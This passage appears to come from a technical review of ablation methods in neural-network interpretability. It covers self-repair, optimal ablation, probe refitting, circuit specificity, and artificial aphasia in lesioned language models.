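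The second is "anti-erasure", which arises because some late neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts this as 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function. A few neurons often produced much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in its layer, offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons involved differed between prompts.

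Rushing and Nanda also thought that some later heads might really take over. On this view, each layer works on the unfinished part of the prediction, and a head that completes a task also removes the signal that the task needs doing. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. This result fits the idea, though they acknowledged that heads with other functions do not seem to be repaired this way.

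### Repair as the release of an existing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation: later components already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, and ablation merely releases this opposition. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

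Their task was to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, the "core", that accounted for slightly more than half of the models' ability to tell the two apart. Let m be the average of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Replacing the activation with a value v then amounts to a dose

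λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the activation is 6 on the current prompt and 2 on its opposite, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. Leaving the activation at 6 gives λ = 1, the intact model. Setting it to 4 gives λ = 0, which removes the difference between true and false, and setting it to 2 gives λ = −1, a complete swap. Zero ablation gives λ = 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, outside the natural range of −1 to 1, so it not only removes the signal but also pushes the neuron past its value for the opposite answer.

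Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later "direction", usually a single neuron, supported the right verdict at each dose. They found that this contribution E followed a straight line within the natural range:

E = own + γλ

"Own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. If own = 1 and γ = −2, then E is −1 in the intact model, so the direction opposes the right verdict. At λ = 0, E is +1. An experimenter who saw only this rise might conclude that the direction had begun to compensate, even though the way it responds to the core had not changed.

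Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of them had a negative slope, as in the example. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. This counts against an abrupt switch, but another smooth curve might fit equally well. Outside the natural range, the responses levelled off and the lines no longer predicted them.

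The evidence is also narrow, coming mostly from one true/false task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share with negative slopes may not hold for the rest of the network. They also accept that a component that barely responds in the intact model could still switch on after an ablation.

They also tested GPT-2's name circuit, whose parts other researchers had chosen. They varied the signal in two name mover heads and examined the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of these were backup heads. The backup heads' slopes were between −0.02 and −0.13. A head that Wang and colleagues had found to push against the right name had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89.

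A head with a negative slope can still support the right answer. With own = 3 and γ = −1, for example, a head contributes 2 in the intact model and 3 when the signal is gone. It supports the right answer both times, and more strongly when the name movers fail, so it could reasonably be called a backup. The backup heads in Gong's experiment fit this pattern better than opposition, since together they already favoured the right name before the ablation, though Gong and colleagues measured only direct effects. The straight line shows that compensation can be gradual and already in place, but not that all compensation is the release of an opposition.

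Ahmad and colleagues' account is closer to Rushing and Nanda's than the disagreement suggests, because anti-erasure also involves the weakening of an opposing effect. Ahmad and colleagues extend this idea to many more components and suggest a reason for the noise. In their task, resample ablation may take a replacement from a statement with the same answer, which leaves the signal almost unchanged, or from one with the opposite answer, which reverses it. Some of the variation could therefore come from which replacement is drawn. They did not test this on the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used.

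The two groups also differ on how much compensation rescaling explains. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it. Both estimates could be right, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the activations of one or two neurons, which need not shrink the residual stream, while Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of whole heads. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when normalization was held fixed, so rescaling cannot explain most of that growth.

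### Disagreement without repair

Researchers sometimes infer self-repair because a part looks important under activation patching but dispensable under ablation. Activation patching copies a part's activation from a run on a different input to see whether the network's decision follows. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that redundancy alone can cause the two methods to disagree in this way.

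In the simplest version of Khemais's example, a network adds the outputs of two units and answers A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. On one input each unit outputs −0.5, so the total is −1 and the answer is B. On another input each outputs 1, and the answer is A. Patching one unit, by copying its activation from the second input into the first, gives −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and changes the answer to A. Ablating that unit instead, by setting it to zero, gives −0.5 and leaves the answer at B. The same holds for the other unit. Each unit therefore appears able to decide the answer alone when patched, yet both seem unimportant when ablated. The results differ even though no part of the network has compensated for the ablated unit.

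The methods disagree because patching depends on the difference between a unit's activations on the two inputs, while zero ablation depends only on its activation on the current input. In Ahmad's terms, the patch is a dose of −1 and the zero ablation is a dose of ⅓, which leaves a third of the unit's signal. Khemais's proof assumes that the parts contribute independently, which is not strictly true of a transformer, though small transformers trained on artificial tasks showed the same kind of disagreement. An experimenter who wants to establish self-repair has to measure how later components change after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, or prevent them from changing, as Gong and colleagues did.

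## Better-controlled ablations, 2020–2026

### Choosing the replacement value

Khemais's two units seemed crucial or unnecessary depending on what replaced their activations. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is often the worst. If a unit's activation always lies between 3 and 5, the later units never received a 0 from it during training. So if the network fails when the activation is set to zero, it may have needed the unit's information, or the unfamiliar value may have disrupted the later units.

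*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first kind of harm deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing also occurs when the value that replaces a part's output is ordinary but wrong for the current input, such as one that makes a classifier treat a dog as a cat. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the network relied on the part.

The usual alternatives to zero ablation still allow some spoofing. Mean ablation can set a unit to a value it never produces, as it probably did in Morcos and colleagues' classifiers. Resample ablation uses a realistic value, but that value can contradict what the rest of the network has computed about the current input.

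Resampling also makes a larger change than mean ablation. Suppose a unit outputs 3 and 5 equally often. Mean ablation always moves the output by 1. Resampling doesn't change it half the time and moves it by 2 the other half, so the average squared change is 2 instead of 1. Kousar and Zia compared the two methods in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), using an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which scan the image as a sequence. Resampling did significantly more harm than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks they tested, and significantly less in none.

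Li and Janson's optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact network's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. E averages L over the inputs of a task. In practice, Li and Janson start with a at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

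In theory, no replacement that ignores the current input can give a lower average loss than the optimal constant. Suppose resampling draws 3 half the time, with a loss of 0.4, and 5 half the time, with a loss of 0.2. The average loss is 0.3, but always using 5 would give 0.2, and the optimal constant is at least as good as 5. Neither resampling nor a constant carries information about the current input, so the extra 0.1 must come from spoofing.

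Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small's task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. For a typical part, most of the harm measured by the older methods came from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to the rest of the model.

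The methods also ranked the parts differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with one from the same sentence with different names and so introduces few contradictions. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. Unlike counterfactual ablation, which requires a suitable matching sentence for every prompt, optimal ablation works on any task.

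A part can score low under optimal ablation even if the network needs its output. If the part contributes the same thing on every prompt in the task, the constant can supply it, and the part will look unimportant. Later components can also compensate for the loss.

### Checking what was removed

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that existing code meant to disable single attention heads in GPT-2 small did not do so. Each layer of the model places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and then mixes them. The code set a head-sized slice to zero after the mixing rather than before it.

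Suppose two heads output a and b, and the mixing step turns these into a + b and a − b. Setting a to zero before mixing leaves b and −b, which removes the first head's contribution, but if a + b is set to zero after mixing, both heads still contribute through a − b.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task in which the model reads four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The correlation was also close to zero in DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same type.

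This mistake is easy to miss because a faulty ablation also changes the model's output and produces a plausible ranking. To guard against it, Huang's code checks that only the intended slice is zero just before the mixing. A similar check on the filters' final output would show whether Meyes and colleagues silenced the filters they removed from VGG-19.

Researchers also ablate directions, which are combinations of units, to remove a particular piece of information. They often find the direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the information from a layer's activations, then delete it and see whether the network still does its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tried this on small networks that tracked how deeply brackets were nested or whether a string contained an odd number of ones. After each deletion, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. Probe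 accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion in one network and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another, so the information was still there.

Jiang explains this with a layer that stores an answer y twice, as (y, y). If a probe detects the first copy, the experimenter deletes it, leaving (0, y). If the rest of the network uses the first copy, performance collapses even though the answer is still available. If it uses the second copy, performance doesn't change, even though the network depends on the answer. So neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the network needed the information.

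Jiang's remedy is iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. The experimenter trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting all these directions from two pretrained models as they ran removed 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. In one model, deleting the full set removed almost all of its accuracy, although deleting a single direction had lowered it by only 0.02%.

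Deleting random directions controls for the number of directions deleted, but not for other information that the probes' directions may encode. The method can also miss information that a linear probe cannot detect. Even so, training one new probe after an ablation takes little compute and can prevent a false positive or a false negative.

### Comparing the damage with other damage

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and none of the sums in a second task. An ablation can't lower a score of 0% (a floor effect). Near 100%, an ablation may cut the probability of the right word from 90% to 60% without changing the model's answer (a ceiling effect). Huang therefore measured the natural logarithm (in nats) of the probability the model gave to the right answer. This measure can change even when accuracy doesn't.

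The five heads that look most important out of 144 probably rank so high partly by chance, so Huang chose them on 100 prompts and measured their effects on another 100. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average for randomly chosen heads was 0.029 nats. Removing any of 1,000 random sets of five heads did less harm than removing the chosen five, even when Huang drew the random sets from the same layers.

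This shows that the heads matter for copying, but not that they are specialized for it. In the main experiment, removing them raised the loss by 0.139 nats more on copying than on arithmetic, and about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. In a larger rerun, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, the difference was distinguishable from the effect of removing random heads. But arithmetic is a poor comparison task because these models cannot do it. A task that the model performs well would give a better test.

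Random heads can also be an unfair comparison if their outputs are smaller, because removing them then disturbs the network less. To match the size of the disturbance, Kousar and Zia took the changes that mean ablation makes to a block's output and shuffled them across channels, so changes of 3, 0 and −1 might become −1, 3 and 0. The shuffled change is equally large and enters the network at the same point, but is no longer related to what the block computed. Zhou and colleagues' random mixtures served a similar purpose but did not match the size of the disturbance.

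In the smallest version of MambaVision, the shuffled changes did almost the same harm as the real ablations. The difference averaged 0.016 percentage points across the 12 blocks, so the harm depended mostly on where the disturbance entered. The test did detect larger differences in two classifiers that use only attention, where some real ablations did more harm than their shuffled versions, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 points in Swin-T. The difference in MambaVision was also limited by the small effect of removing a block, which averaged only 0.34 points. Relative to the total damage, the content of MambaVision's blocks mattered about as much as in Swin-T, though much less than in DeiT-Small.

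Shuffling can do more damage than the ablation itself. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation, perhaps because it moved large changes into channels that normally vary little. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of some changes while leaving them in their own channels. This gave nearly the same result for MambaVision.

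When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision, it lost 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. It lost only 7.8 points when they made shuffled changes to the same six blocks, even when they shuffled blocks in the same stage of the network in the same way. The blocks' computations do matter, but the network can largely do without any one block.

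Researchers who study circuits usually compare removing a circuit with removing random parts of the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) added a harder comparison, removing the circuit for a different task. They studied six tasks in five language models and used two methods to estimate how much each part mattered for each prompt. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts.

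When the parts were whole heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's circuit usually did more harm than removing random parts of the same number and type. But it did hardly more harm than removing another task's circuit. The difference in accuracy was 0.7 points with one method and 5.4 with the other. The circuits mostly shared the same MLP blocks. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing a set of parts can therefore do more harm than removing random parts only because every task needs that set.

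Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But a task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt, compared with roughly 80–90% for heads and blocks. So neither kind of circuit describes well how the model does a task in general. These conclusions also held under mean ablation.

### Cognitive domains in large language models

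In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used single neurons to examine whether language models divide up their work as the brain does. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. Neuroscientists associate each of these domains with a different network in the brain.

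For each task, Han and colleagues found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. They replaced those neurons' activations with their values on a slightly altered prompt, such as "86 + 16" instead of "86 + 15", and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This replacement pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, but mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

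Within-domain losses varied widely: 32.0% for formal reasoning, 20.4% for language, 16.0% for physical reasoning and 7.9% for social reasoning. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight would lower the overall average to about 19%. In all four domains, within-domain losses still exceeded cross-domain losses, which ranged from less than 0.5% to 4.1%.

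Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the grouping. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of the words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer division depends on the model being able to do the tasks.

The comparison with the brain is looser. The neurons for different domains are mostly separate, but they lie in many of the same layers rather than in distinct regions. Two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Many of the tasks have also never been studied in human brains, and Plaut had shown that a double dissociation need not reflect separate modules.

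### Do damaged language models develop aphasia?

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, as in Broca's and Wernicke's patients. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested whether damaged models show the same symptoms. In each of five models with about a billion parameters, they set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. Another language model, Gemini, then checked for symptoms of aphasia in the damaged models' answers and in 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia.

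The models showed the full range of symptoms, but in very different proportions from the human texts. Gemini marked the meaning as unclear in 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the models' answers. It found word-finding difficulty in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the answers, and repetitive loops in 10.9% and 43.4%. The models' figures include answers from undamaged models, which probably lowers them, but this cannot explain why loops were so much more common in the models. Some of the loops are better explained by the models always choosing the most likely next word, which encourages repetition.

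Two other groups reported damage with effects that looked more like aphasia. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two models on the speech of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which units contributed most to the learning. They then damaged the highest-ranked units in the original models, up to 2% of all units. This lowered scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test more than random damage of the same size did. One model with its Broca units damaged answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes".

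The clinical score measures the severity of an impairment but does not identify its symptoms. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, barely above the aphasia cut-off of 93.8, so slight damage of any kind could put them below it. In one of the two models, damage to the Broca units and damage to the Wernicke units produced similar scores. The evidence for two distinct types of aphasia therefore comes largely from a few sample answers.

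*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) measured the type of aphasia directly. It trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia and the garbled text of a broken model. It then searched for attention heads whose removal led the classifier to label a model's story of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, as aphasic. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases across 11 models, and human experts agreed with 90% of the labels they checked.

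Lesions chosen to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia in the answer used for the search produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts, though they still damaged the models' language in general. The two kinds of lesion typically shared about half of the heads in the smaller lesion. The classifier could recognise the types on other prompts, since 67 of 153 such answers showed the intended type when the researchers left the heads intact and instead added a direction derived from patients' speech to the model's activations.

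Much of the disagreement comes from how the groups chose their lesions. Roll and colleagues damaged components without regard to the result and reported the typical outcome, while the other two groups selected parts for their connection to aphasia. A search over many combinations of heads can find one that produces a Broca-like result even if no group of heads has a Broca-like function. When Roll and colleagues looked for lesions whose effects resembled particular types of aphasia, they also found some.

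The size of the lesions matters too. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after damaging a single layer, but symptoms returned when they damaged several layers at once. The head search could remove heads throughout a model, including 101 from one with 13 billion parameters. It also penalised repetition during text generation, which would have reduced the loops. Whether the damage resembles aphasia symptom by symptom is still in dispute. Scoring Wang, Zheng and colleagues' damaged models with Roll's list of symptoms would test this directly.
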